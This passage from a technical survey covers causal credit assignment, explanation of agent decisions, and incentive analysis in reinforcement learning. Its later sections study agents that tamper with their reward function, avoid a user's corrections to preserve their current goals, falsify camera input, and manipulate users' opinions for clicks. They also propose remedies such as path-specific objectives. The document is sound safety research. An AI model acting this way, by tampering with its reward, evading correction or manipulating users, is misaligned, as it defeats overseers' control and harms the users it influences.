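The Solver's solo answer is a fresh sample, so the credit compares two independent runs and does not show whether this particular answer would have been right without the Thinker. Because the runs are independent, $R_{\text{solo}}$ is a valid baseline, but subtracting it adds noise. If the pair is right 80 per cent of the time and the Solver alone 50 per cent, the difference has a variance of 0.41, compared with 0.16 for the joint score.

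In the main experiments, the optimiser also subtracts the average over several attempts at the same problem. The solo score has the same expected value in every attempt, so that value cancels and only the noise remains. The implementation also squashes the difference into a fixed range, which complicates this slightly. It is therefore unclear why the Thinker should learn better from this credit than from the shared score.

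The results do not settle the matter. The table gives percentages of correct answers on two sets of problems.

| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, counterfactual credit | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

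Each figure comes from a single training run. The standard error of one score on MATH500's 500 problems is about two percentage points, so each gain on that benchmark is within the noise. AMC23 is much smaller, so each problem changes the score by 2.5 points.

Other methods change a single message instead of removing an agent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes C3, which estimates what the team would have scored if one message had been replaced or removed. C3 needs more computation as the conversation gets longer and the number of messages grows. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that when the written record contains the whole state, one can restart a team from any point in it. One can then run the counterfactual that Foerster and colleagues could only estimate, including everything the teammates do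 afterwards.

*Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) uses the same random numbers in the original run and the alternative one, which comes closest to a counterfactual about a single episode. A language model's randomness comes from its sampling program, so anyone who runs the program can record the noise instead of inferring it. The coupling between the two runs is also known, because it is part of the program. Randomness from outside, such as a changing website, would still have to be inferred or held fixed.

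### Credit for keeping a tool's output

An agent that uses tools can have a similar problem even when it works alone. A data-analysis agent, for example, accumulates long outputs from database queries and has to shorten them to save space. If it cuts something it needs later, it has to call the tool again. *TRACER* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to decide how much of each output to keep.

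To assign credit, a separate network predicts how many repeated tool calls and total tokens will follow the chosen cuts. It then predicts both again with one output kept in full and the others cut as before. The policy gets credit for the tokens that a cut saves immediately, minus any predicted increase in later repeated calls and total tokens. The credit is for the decision to shorten an output, not for the decision to call the tool.

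The network predicts this counterfactual, and Lin and colleagues claim no formal causal guarantee for it. The network has to extrapolate because the policy seldom keeps a full output and the training data exclude the preliminary runs that kept everything. Lin and colleagues tested the predictions by restarting the agent from saved points, with and without the full output, using three paired random seeds. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.66 and agreed in direction 84 per cent of the time.

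Across three ways of shortening text, the trained policy used 29 to 46 per cent fewer tokens than keeping everything, with similar success rates. A version without counterfactual credit, which spread the blame for repeated calls evenly over all the outputs, already achieved most of this saving. Among successful runs, counterfactual credit reduced token use by a further 3.4 to 4.7 per cent, and it raised the overall success rate by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

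## Explaining an agent's decisions to people

The credit assigned to actions during training only has to be right on average, but people who use an agent or are responsible for it ask about particular decisions. They want to know what the agent was trading off, why it acted as it did, and what would have been better.

An explanation of an agent's decision can be true of the environment but wrong about the agent. For example, a program might recommend a suitable drug only because of a quirk in its training data. A doctor could give a good medical reason for the drug, but that reason would have played no part in the program's choice. So it matters whether an explanation describes the policy's computation, the environment, or a model the explainer has assumed. It also matters whether the explanation helps people understand the agent better.

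### What was it trading off?

Designers often build a reward from several parts. The reward for the computer game Dota 2, for example, adds up more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth. An ordinary Q-value mixes them into one number. Researchers had already kept such parts separate to speed up learning when Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used them to explain choices. Each named component $c$ has its own reward and its own Q-function, and both add up to the usual totals:

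$$R(s,a)=\sum_c R_c(s,a),\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_c Q^\pi_c(s,a)$$

To explain why the agent preferred action $a_1$ to $a_2$, one subtracts component by component:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Suppose an agent chooses drug A over drug B with these values:

| | Recovery | Days in hospital | Pain | Side effects | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 9 | −2 | −1 | −4 | −1 | 1 |
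| Drug B | 6 | −4 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Difference | +3 | +2 | +1 | −3.5 | −0.5 | +2 |

A long list of differences can be hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation. It keeps the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Drug A's disadvantages add up to 4. Better recovery (3) does not outweigh them alone, but better recovery and a shorter stay together (5) do. The explanation also includes the fewest disadvantages needed to show why each of those advantages is necessary. Here side effects (3.5) are enough, because they outweigh either advantage alone.

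The components are only comparable if they all describe the same future behaviour. Each one must therefore learn from the next action that is best overall, moving its estimate towards

$$r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+),\qquad a^+=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_{c'}Q_{c'}(s',a')$$

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that this rule finds the best policy and the correct components when each combination of state and action has its own table entry. An older method, hybrid reward architecture, calculates each component's value as if the agent's next action will be the best one for that component alone. In a small grid world, an agent trained that way stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall instead of taking the treasure or fetching some gold. Its component values showed why. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, whereas one component's value for walking into the wall assumed that the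 agent would fetch the gold afterwards, and another's assumed that it would take the treasure.

The differences describe the policy's computation. The agent picks the action with the highest total, so it would switch to drug B if it estimated drug A's side effects to be more than 2 points worse. This is true even if the learned values are wrong, which makes the method useful for debugging. The differences explain little about the environment. An agent that learns from its own actions does estimate the average effect of each action on each reward component, but there is no variable between the drug and the recovery. The differences don't show how the drug works, which symptoms mattered, or what would have happened to this patient on drug B.

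*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested whether bars for reward components and saliency maps help people understand an agent's decisions. In the study, 124 people with no training in AI watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. Some saw bars for six reward components, some saw saliency maps (which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's values), some saw both and some saw neither. Afterwards they described how the agent made decisions, and researchers scored the descriptions.

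Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars did significantly better than the group that saw neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than people who had not ($p=0.012$), while the effect of saliency maps was weaker ($p=0.086$). A few participants noticed that the agent expected penalties when it should not have. This may be partly due to the training method, a decomposed form of the SARSA algorithm. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that SARSA's values describe the agent as it behaves while exploring, including its random moves.

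### Why this action?

People who ask why an agent took an action often want the steps that lead from that action to its goal. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) get these steps from an action-influence model, an SCM in which every arrow is labelled with an action. A variable can therefore have a different function for each action that affects it. In their StarCraft II example, supply depots and barracks affect the number of army units only when the agent trains new units. Having more units leads to more destroyed enemy units and buildings, which bring the reward.

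To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the method follows the arrows from that action to the rewards and keeps only the first and last steps of the chain. To answer "why not barracks?", it uses the model's functions to simulate the values under which barracks would have been the better choice, and reports how they differ from the actual values. In the paper's example, the agent had one supply depot and the simulation gave three. The explanation was that having more depots served the agent's goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

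A person must draw the graph, and the method then fits a regression for each function using the agent's recorded experience. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up, describes the result as the causal relationships in the agent's knowledge about the world. That seems too strong, because the agent is model-free (it learns to act without learning a model of the environment) and the regressions are separate from its policy. If the agent built depots out of habit from early training, the graph would still supply a sensible strategic reason. The "why not" answers are also computed without inferring noise, so they are not counterfactuals about the recorded game in the sense used so far.

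Madumal and colleagues checked whether the model could predict the agent's next action. They predicted that the agent would take the action whose variable was furthest from its predicted value. With linear regression, these predictions were right 94.7 per cent of the time in StarCraft II, where the agent had four actions, but only 56.9 per cent of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous actions the model cannot represent well. Accurate predictions make an explanation more credible, but they don't show that the policy chooses actions in the same way as the model.

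The best evidence for the method comes from a study of 120 participants, divided equally among four groups. Each participant watched five clips of the agent playing and could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. They then predicted its next move in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
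| Causal graph | 10.90 |
| Causal graph with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants would have earned 8 points by answering "I don't know" every time. They scored higher with the simpler causal explanations than with no explanation ($p=0.006$) or with the list of relevant variables ($p=0.034$). The gain was equivalent to a little more than one extra correct prediction. The more detailed version was not significantly better than no explanation. Participants also found the simpler causal explanations more complete and satisfying than the lists of variables, but they did not rate their own understanding significantly higher, and their trust in the agent did not change significantly.

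### Which features of the situation mattered?

In an action-influence model, actions are labels on arrows, so one cannot ask what caused the action itself. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, make the action a variable with arrows from the features of the state. They then measure how much the action would have changed if feature $i$ had been slightly larger:

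$$w_i=\frac{\big|A_{s_i+\delta}-a\big|}{\delta}$$

Here $a$ is the recorded action, $\delta$ is the size of the change, and $A_{s_i+\delta}$ is the action after the change, with the noise inferred from the record. The graph must be known in advance. The method learns the functions from data and assumes that noise is added to each one, so the noise is the recorded value minus the predicted one. This assumption fixes the coupling, so each question has a single answer.

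The main example is a policy that waters crops. Suppose it supplies $20-0.1H-0.05C$ units of water, where $H$ is humidity and $C$ is crop weight, and that humidity makes crops heavier, with $C=2H+U$. If humidity rises by 1, the policy cuts the water by 0.1 directly and by another 0.1 because the crop is heavier. Humidity therefore has an importance of 0.2. A saliency map, which holds crop weight fixed, would give 0.1.

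The larger number reflects both the policy and the environment. If the policy gave heavier crops more water, with $+0.05C$ instead of $-0.05C$, the two effects would cancel and humidity's importance would be zero, even though the policy uses it. The causal score is right for someone who wants to know what the policy would have done on a more humid day, but an engineer who wants to know which sensors the policy relies on needs the direct effect.

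The same calculation works across time steps, for instance to find how today's humidity affects tomorrow's watering. It works less well when there are only a few possible actions, because a small change in a feature often doesn't change the action. For these cases Wang and colleagues measure the change in the Q-value instead, but they warn that this can rate features as important when they don't affect the choice. Pests, for example, reduce the harvest however much water the crop gets, so they change the Q-value but not the decision. Subtracting the Q-values of two actions, as in the comparison of the two drugs, would cancel such shared effects. Wang and colleagues tested their method in simulations, not on people.

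### What in the plan caused the choice?

Some agents plan, which means that they compute a policy from explicit rewards and transition probabilities. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, build an SCM of that computation. Its variables include every reward $R$, transition probability $T$ and state value $V$, and one of its functions is the planner's own equation:

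$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

The arrows run from later states to earlier ones, since the value of the present depends on the values of possible futures. A second, simpler SCM connects the features of the current state to the action under a fixed policy. Together they support four kinds of explanation, which can refer to:

- features of the current state (F-type)
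- rewards (R-type)
- transition probabilities (T-type)
- future states and their values (V-type).

All of this is a deterministic calculation, so its counterfactuals need no assumption about noise. The drawback is that the method can explain why the agent chose an action but not why the action had the outcome it did.

Nashed and colleagues use an early version of the Halpern–Pearl definition to decide what counts as a cause. Under this definition, other variables may have to change along with the cause. A cause has less responsibility when more of these other variables have to change.

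In one example, a robot has to go left or right. Left leads to goal 1 (reward 80) with probability 0.4 and to goal 2 (−50) with probability 0.6. Right leads to goal 3 (−40) with probability 0.99 and to goal 4 (100) with probability 0.01. Ignoring the small cost of each step, left is worth $0.4\times80-0.6\times50=2$ and right is worth −38.6, so the robot goes left. It would have gone right if goal 3 had been worth more than about 1, or if goal 1 had been worth less than about −22. Both rewards are therefore causes of the decision, with responsibilities of 0.55 for goal 3 and 0.30 for goal 1.

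Goal 2 is the most likely destination, but it is not a cause, because its reward would have to fall below about −118 to change the decision and the analysis only considers rewards between −100 and 100. With a wide enough range, goal 2 would be a cause too. So even an explanation of the policy's own computation depends on which alternatives the explainer allows.

If repairs in this example earn the robot 2 points instead of costing 1, goal 1 stops being a cause of going left. This exposes a design error, because the robot now plans to go to a service point and repair itself over and over, so it will never visit goal 1.

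The exact method works back through the graph layer by layer, trying every combination of values. It requires a plan of limited length, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. To handle larger problems, Nashed and colleagues shorten the horizon, limit how many other variables may change at once, or sample combinations at random. Random sampling never identifies a false cause, but it can miss real ones, especially those with low responsibility. A cause with a responsibility of 0.3 has at most about a 3 per cent chance of being missed in ten independent samples.

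The choice of definition also affects which features are identified as most important. Nashed and colleagues compared two versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition and a method based on Shapley values in four test environments, and the lists of most important features differed by roughly 10 to 20 per cent on average. If the policy is a neural network, its rewards and transition probabilities are not available as readable variables, so in practice only state features can serve as explanations.

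### Which explanations do people prefer?

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a short paper by Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2023), first reported a study in which 189 people watched clips of a simulated car on a motorway. For each clip, they ranked seven explanations by how well they thought each would help someone understand the car's behaviour. Four of the explanations came from the causal framework and three from older, non-causal methods.

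People preferred the causal version of each kind of explanation. Causal explanations based on the current state and on future states tied for first. An older method that also used the current state came next, ahead of the causal explanations based on rewards and on probabilities. The subject of an explanation therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as whether a causal analysis produced it. The future-state explanations also come from a heuristic search that keeps the states contributing most to the plan's value, not from the formal test of causation, so their popularity is not evidence for the formal definition.

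One example suggests why people liked the causal versions. An older method's explanation was that the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal method's explanation added that the car was two seconds from a collision there and that the right lane was empty.

In a second study with about 200 people, Nashed and colleagues told some participants that they were passengers and others that they were drivers who could take over. Participants rated whether each explanation increased their trust and understanding, and whether it was necessary. The most common answer was "somewhat agree". Passengers and drivers differed significantly only in how they rated explanations based on future states. All participants saw explanations from the causal framework, so the study cannot show how much trust or understanding they would have had without the explanations.

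Neither study tested whether people could predict what the car would do. Ratings are a poor substitute for that test, since people in Madumal and colleagues' study got better at predicting the agent without feeling that they understood it significantly better.

### Which decisions mattered?

Someone reviewing a long episode may first want to know which decisions to examine. *Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) ranks a policy's decisions by how much expected reward falls when a random action replaces the chosen one. This method measures the average effect of a decision in the environment, so it needs neither a coupling nor access to the policy's internals.

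To test a ranking, McNamee and Chockler kept the policy's highest-ranked decisions and made all the others random. If the ranking is good, keeping a few decisions should recover most of the original reward. In twenty small grid worlds with lava to avoid, the causal ranking did about as well as an older one based on correlations between random actions and failure. The causal ranking can also overlook decisions that matter only in combination, because it changes one decision at a time. If either of two turns would keep the agent out of the lava, replacing just one doesn't lower the reward, so both look unimportant. McNamee and Chockler leave such combinations to future work and did not test whether the rankings help people.

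### What should have been done instead?

After a bad outcome, people want to know which different choices would have helped. Tsirtsis and colleagues look for the best alternative that changes at most $k$ of the recorded actions. They use the Gumbel-max model to calculate the counterfactual transition probabilities $\tilde P_t$. Their algorithm then works backwards from the end of the episode and keeps track of how many changes remain. Let $h_t(s,c)$ be the highest expected reward from step $t$ onwards, starting in state $s$ with $c$ changes left:

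$$h_t(s,c)=\max\begin{cases}R(s,a_t)+\sum_{s'}\tilde P_t(s'\mid s,a_t)\,h_{t+1}(s',c)\\[1ex]\max_{a\ne a_t}\Big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\tilde P_t(s'\mid s,a)\,h_{t+1}(s',c-1)\Big]\end{cases}$$

The first line keeps the recorded action $a_t$. The second uses one change, so it applies only when $c$ is at least 1. With 5 states, 11 actions, 20 steps and 3 changes, there are about 1.2 million alternative action sequences, but the algorithm needs only on the order of 16,500 operations.

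The result is a policy rather than a fixed list of actions, because the patient's counterfactual condition at each step is uncertain. Running the policy several times gives several possible explanations, each with its own sequence of actions.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied this to 73 people who had received 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression in a clinical trial. The state was one of five levels of severity, the action was the theme the therapist chose for the session, and milder symptoms earned a higher reward. With up to three changes of theme, the improvement was small for most patients and exceeded 3 per cent for only a fifth. They take this to suggest that most therapists' choices were close to optimal, but a model with only five levels of severity may be too coarse to reveal better choices.

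For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5 per cent. The suggested changes fell mostly on three sessions, the first of which came just as the patient was getting worse after a partial recovery. The algorithm replaced some sessions on cognitive restructuring, which teaches patients to question unhelpful thoughts, with behavioural activation, which encourages them to resume activities. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial found this sensible, since restructuring is very difficult when symptoms are severe.

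These explanations describe the environment through an assumed model and leave out the therapist's reasoning. The transition probabilities came from the same patients' records, so they may be confounded if therapists chose themes in response to things a severity score does not capture. The explanations also depend on the Gumbel-max model, as Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge.

Even a correct answer of this kind does not show that the original decision was wrong. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of patients recover with treatment and 50 per cent would recover without it. If a treated patient did not recover, the chance that they would have recovered without treatment is 0 if the noise follows the shared ordering, 0.5 if it is independent, and 1 if it follows the reversed ordering. In the last two cases, the best alternative in hindsight is not to treat, although treatment was the right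 choice given what the doctor knew. A doctor who therefore left the next patient untreated would lower that patient's chance of recovery from 0.8 to 0.5. Tsirtsis and colleagues have not yet shown their explanations to therapists, so nobody knows what lessons therapists would draw from them.

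## Agents as parts of the causal graph, and rewards that depend on the policy

Causal graphs can help explain the decisions of an existing policy. They can also show, before training, which parts of the environment an agent could influence to gain reward. Designers need to know this if those parts include a user's opinions or the program that computes the reward.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which each node is labelled as a decision, utility or chance node. The agent maximises the expected sum of the utilities. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) notes that ordinary causal graphs lack these labels, and that a multi-agent version of the diagram is needed when agents respond to one another.

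Arrows into chance and utility nodes stand for causal influence, as before. An arrow into a decision node is an information arrow, which means that the agent knows the variable the arrow starts from when it chooses. In an MDP, the states are chance nodes, the actions are decisions and the rewards are utilities. Arrows run from $s_t$ and $a_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ and from $s_t$ to $r_t$, and an information arrow runs from $s_t$ to $a_t$. If the agent does not know the reward function, the diagram has an extra node for it, with arrows to the rewards but none to the actions. The actions then also need arrows from earlier states and rewards, because the agent can learn about the function from them.

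The graph looks much like that of the SCM built earlier, but the actions have no functions yet. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a structural causal influence model, which has independent noise for every node and a function for every node except the decision. Choosing a policy supplies the missing function and turns the model into an ordinary SCM. The paper's results cover diagrams with a single decision. For an MDP, one can treat the choice of the whole policy as that decision, or assume a fixed policy for all later actions.

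The formalism is still in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses it to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) constructs the utility nodes from a causal graph. It splits the total value into local terms, each depending on one variable and its direct effects, and gives every non-zero term its own utility node.

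### Instrumental control incentives

Suppose a recommender system chooses posts $D$ for a user. The posts affect the user's opinions $O$, and both affect the number of clicks $U$, which the system maximises. The designers want it to match posts to the user's interests, not to change the user's opinions to get more clicks.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues define an incentive to control a variable $X$ by asking what would happen if the decision affected the utility only through $X$. Let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would have under decision $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ the utility if $X$ took that value while the actual decision stayed the same. (This is a mixed case of the kind that natural interventions produce.) There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative $d$ gives

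$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{PA}_D\big]\ne\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U\mid \mathrm{PA}_D\big]$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_D$ is what the agent knows when it decides.

For the recommender, let $D$ be 1 for political posts and 0 for others, and suppose political posts agitate the user, so that $O=D$. The expected number of clicks is $0.3+0.1D+0.2O$. Political posts are the best choice, with 0.6 expected clicks. If the user saw political posts but stayed as calm as other posts would have left them, the expected number would be 0.4. These numbers differ, so the system has an incentive to control the user's opinions.

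The graph alone determines where such incentives are possible. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. If there is no directed path from $D$ to $X$, changing the decision does not change $X$. If there is none from $X$ to a utility node, changing $X$ does not change the utility $U$. In both cases $U_{X_d}=U$ for every value of the noise. Conversely, *Agent Incentives* shows that whenever there is a directed path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node, one can choose functions for the nodes that create the incentive.

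"Admits" therefore means that some model with this graph has the incentive, though a particular model may not. Suppose agitation raises clicks by 0.2 for half of the users and lowers them by 0.2 for the other half, and the system cannot tell the two groups apart. Agitation still affects every user's clicks, so the graph is unchanged and the criterion still holds. The expected number of clicks is now $0.3+0.1D$. Political posts are still best, with 0.4 expected clicks, but this model lacks the incentive because the expected number would be the same if the user had stayed calm.

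A missing path is therefore more informative than a present one. *MONA* (2025) uses the criterion this way to analyse a training method that optimises each action only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The paper proves that an agent trained this way has no control incentive on later states and rewards. It also states that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does have one, but the criterion shows only that the graph allows such an incentive.

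The graph does not show how strong an incentive is, so a real incentive may be weak. Even without an incentive to change a variable, an optimal policy may always change it as a side effect that brings no reward.

### Tampering with the reward function

The reward function is usually a program running on a computer, which a capable agent might be able to alter. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, put it into the diagram as a variable. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in place at step $t$, so that the agent receives $r_t=R(s_t;\Theta_t)$. The agent's actions and the user's corrections can both change $\Theta_t$. The diagram then has the path $a_1\to\Theta_2\to r_2$, so the agent may have an incentive to change the reward function. (It has none if the function already gives every state the highest reward.)

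In their example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds there, but the initial reward function rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also use two squares to switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

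One remedy is to judge future states by the present reward function. At step $k$, the agent maximises

$$\sum_{t>k}R(s_t;\Theta_k)\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\sum_{t>k}R(s_t;\Theta_t)$$

The agent cannot affect $\Theta_k$, because $\Theta_k was set before the action. But the agent's goal may now change from step to step, and its behaviour depends on whether it plans for this. If it does, it has a reason to protect its present reward function, because a different one would make it act differently later. This incentive follows the path $a_1\to\Theta_2\to a_2\to s_3$, and then to the reward that its present reward function gives $s_3$. The agent therefore avoids the user and collects rocks. If it instead plans as though its present reward function will guide all its later actions, this path disappears, and the agent neither avoids the user nor touches the switches.

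That second agent ends up collecting diamonds only because the user stands on its direct route. It has no more reason to seek a correction than to avoid one. The result also assumes that the reward function affects only the agent's own behaviour. If other agents could read the reward function and cooperated only with agents that had certain goals, the agent would benefit from changing it.

Another remedy is to make the reward depend on something the agent cannot influence. The agent can treat the user's intended reward function as a hidden fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. Or it can maximise the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy.

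| Agent | Reward function it maximises | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | the one in place at each step | sets both switches to +1, collects everything |
| Current reward, plans for changes | the present one | avoids the user, collects rocks |
| Current reward, ignores changes | the present one | passes the user, collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | the intended one, inferred from corrections | goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
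| Counterfactual | the one a safe policy would have led to | predicts the correction, collects diamonds |

The last two agents can still gain by getting more information about the reward function, possibly by unwelcome means such as interrogating the user. Direct learning also needs a correct model of how corrections relate to what the user wants, and the agent cannot learn this model from data because it never observes the intended reward. The counterfactual agent avoids this problem but must predict what the user would have done under the safe policy.

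An agent can also falsify the reward function's input without changing the function, for example by taping pictures of diamonds to its camera. Everitt and colleagues suggest computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the latest image, since an agent that taped up the pictures can know that the diamonds are fake. This works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly and the agent has no incentive to change how it forms them. None of these remedies helps if the intended reward function was a poor description of the task.

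### Learning a reward while maximising it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while maximising it. A learning process assigns a probability $P(R\mid h)$ to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The history depends on the policy, so the reward function is a descendant of the policy in the causal graph.

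The process is uninfluenceable if the environment $\mu$ alone determines how likely each reward function is and the history only provides evidence about the environment:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

A weaker condition, unriggability, requires only that the expected reward function be the same under every policy.

In one example, a child decides on a career by asking one parent. The child will earn a reward of 10 if the parent answers "banker" and a reward of 1 if the parent answers "doctor".

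| What the parents would answer | Chance of "banker" from the mother | From the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same, banker or doctor with equal probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| independently, each with equal probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| mother always banker, father always doctor | 1 | 0 | riggable |

In the third case, the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask. Riggable processes can even make it worthwhile to choose an action that is worse under every possible reward function. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1, whichever career follows. A banker and a doctor would then each have been better off asking the father. The child still asks the mother, because the gain of 9 from doing so is larger than the loss of 1.

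The first two cases differ only in their coupling, as in the example of the two doors with one coin toss or two. In the second case, there is a 1/4 chance that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", in which case the child's choice of parent determines the career. Similarly, Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process, there is another set of environments with the same observable probabilities in which an uninfluenceable process has the same expected reward function.

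An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function has probability 1/2 with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning, so it will swap.

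### Counting only reward that arrives by permitted routes

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises several of these remedies. It calls part of the state "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want from it and deliberate influence could easily do harm. A user's political views are an example. The agent should be free to earn reward in other ways, but not by changing the delicate variables $Z$.

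A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through $Z$. It scores an action $a$ by the return $a$ would bring if the delicate variables $Z$ took the values $Z_{\bar a}$ they would have had under a default action $\bar a$. In the diagram of this objective, no arrow leads from the action to $Z$, so the agent has no incentive to control $Z$. The score depends on the default action, just as credit measured against a reference policy depends on that policy.

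In a small test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way would give 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into a river, which gives no reward by itself. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates its actions as though the person will stay on the path, so it goes the long way.

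The agent still reacts to changes that have already happened. When Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random 10 per cent of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short route, earning an average reward of 1.43. Whether that is acceptable depends on the case. The objective removes the motive for pushing but does not make the agent prevent accidents.

A simulated recommender system showed the same limit. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variables are stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing them seldom does harm. Farquhar and colleagues note that earlier methods relied on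 this condition without stating it. These include optimising the current reward function, which holds the delicate variable fixed, and optimising a counterfactual reward function, which takes the variable's value from a safe policy.

Experiments can identify path-specific effects only within a single step, so an exact calculation otherwise needs a known simulator or further assumptions. An inaccurate estimate of $Z_{\bar a}$ may make the agent perform worse, but it still removes the agent's incentive to change $Z$, as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action.

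### When the environment responds to the policy

So far the policy has affected the environment only through the actions it produces. Sometimes it also affects the environment directly. For example, other drivers who know that a type of self-driving car is always careful may cut in front of it more often, whatever the car does on a particular day. An experiment that chose a careful or an aggressive style at random each day would not detect this effect, because other drivers would not know which style the car was using that day.

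*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) models such cases as Newcomblike decision processes. These are MDPs in which the transitions $T(s,a,\pi)$ and rewards $R(s,a,s',\pi)$ depend on the policy as well as on the state and action. In the graph, an arrow goes from the policy to the next state or the reward, bypassing the action.

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box with money only if it expects you to leave a second, transparent box alone. In their version, the agent can take one box ($a_1$) or both ($a_2$), and the predictor's guess is in effect a random draw from the agent's policy. If $p$ is the probability that the policy takes one box, the opaque box contains 10 with probability $p$, and the other box always contains 5. The expected rewards are

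$$q(a_1)=10p,\qquad q(a_2)=10p+5,\qquad \mathbb{E}[r]=p\,q(a_1)+(1-p)\,q(a_2)=5+5p$$

For any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But the best policy always takes one box and earns 10, while a policy that always takes both earns 5.

A value-based learner estimates the Q-value of each action and increasingly chooses the action with the higher estimate. Here it correctly learns that $a_2$ always yields 5 more reward, but it ends up with the worst policy. The effect of intervening on one action no longer indicates the effect of intervening on the policy, because changing the policy also changes how the rewards arise. Confounding is not the cause, since the agent's own random choice determines the action.

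The formula from the start of this report also fails here, although Bell and colleagues do not analyse policy gradients. If $\theta$ is the log-odds of taking one box, the formula gives $p(1-p)\big(q(a_1)-q(a_2)\big)=-5p(1-p)$, but the true derivative of $5+5p$ is $+5p(1-p)$. The sign is wrong because the formula's derivation assumes that changing the policy leaves the reward probabilities unchanged.

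### What value-based learners converge to

Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it might take has the highest Q-value when the agent follows that policy. They prove that if a value-based learner converges to a policy, that policy is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. The theorem assumes that the learner's Q-value estimates become accurate and that it eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. For standard algorithms such as Q-learning, the estimates become accurate if the learner keeps exploring and the environment's response is a continuous function of the policy.

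In Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is the only strongly ratifiable policy. A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes have equal Q-values. The theorems therefore do not rule out a learner that settles on taking one box, but it would do so because it had stopped trying the two-box option.

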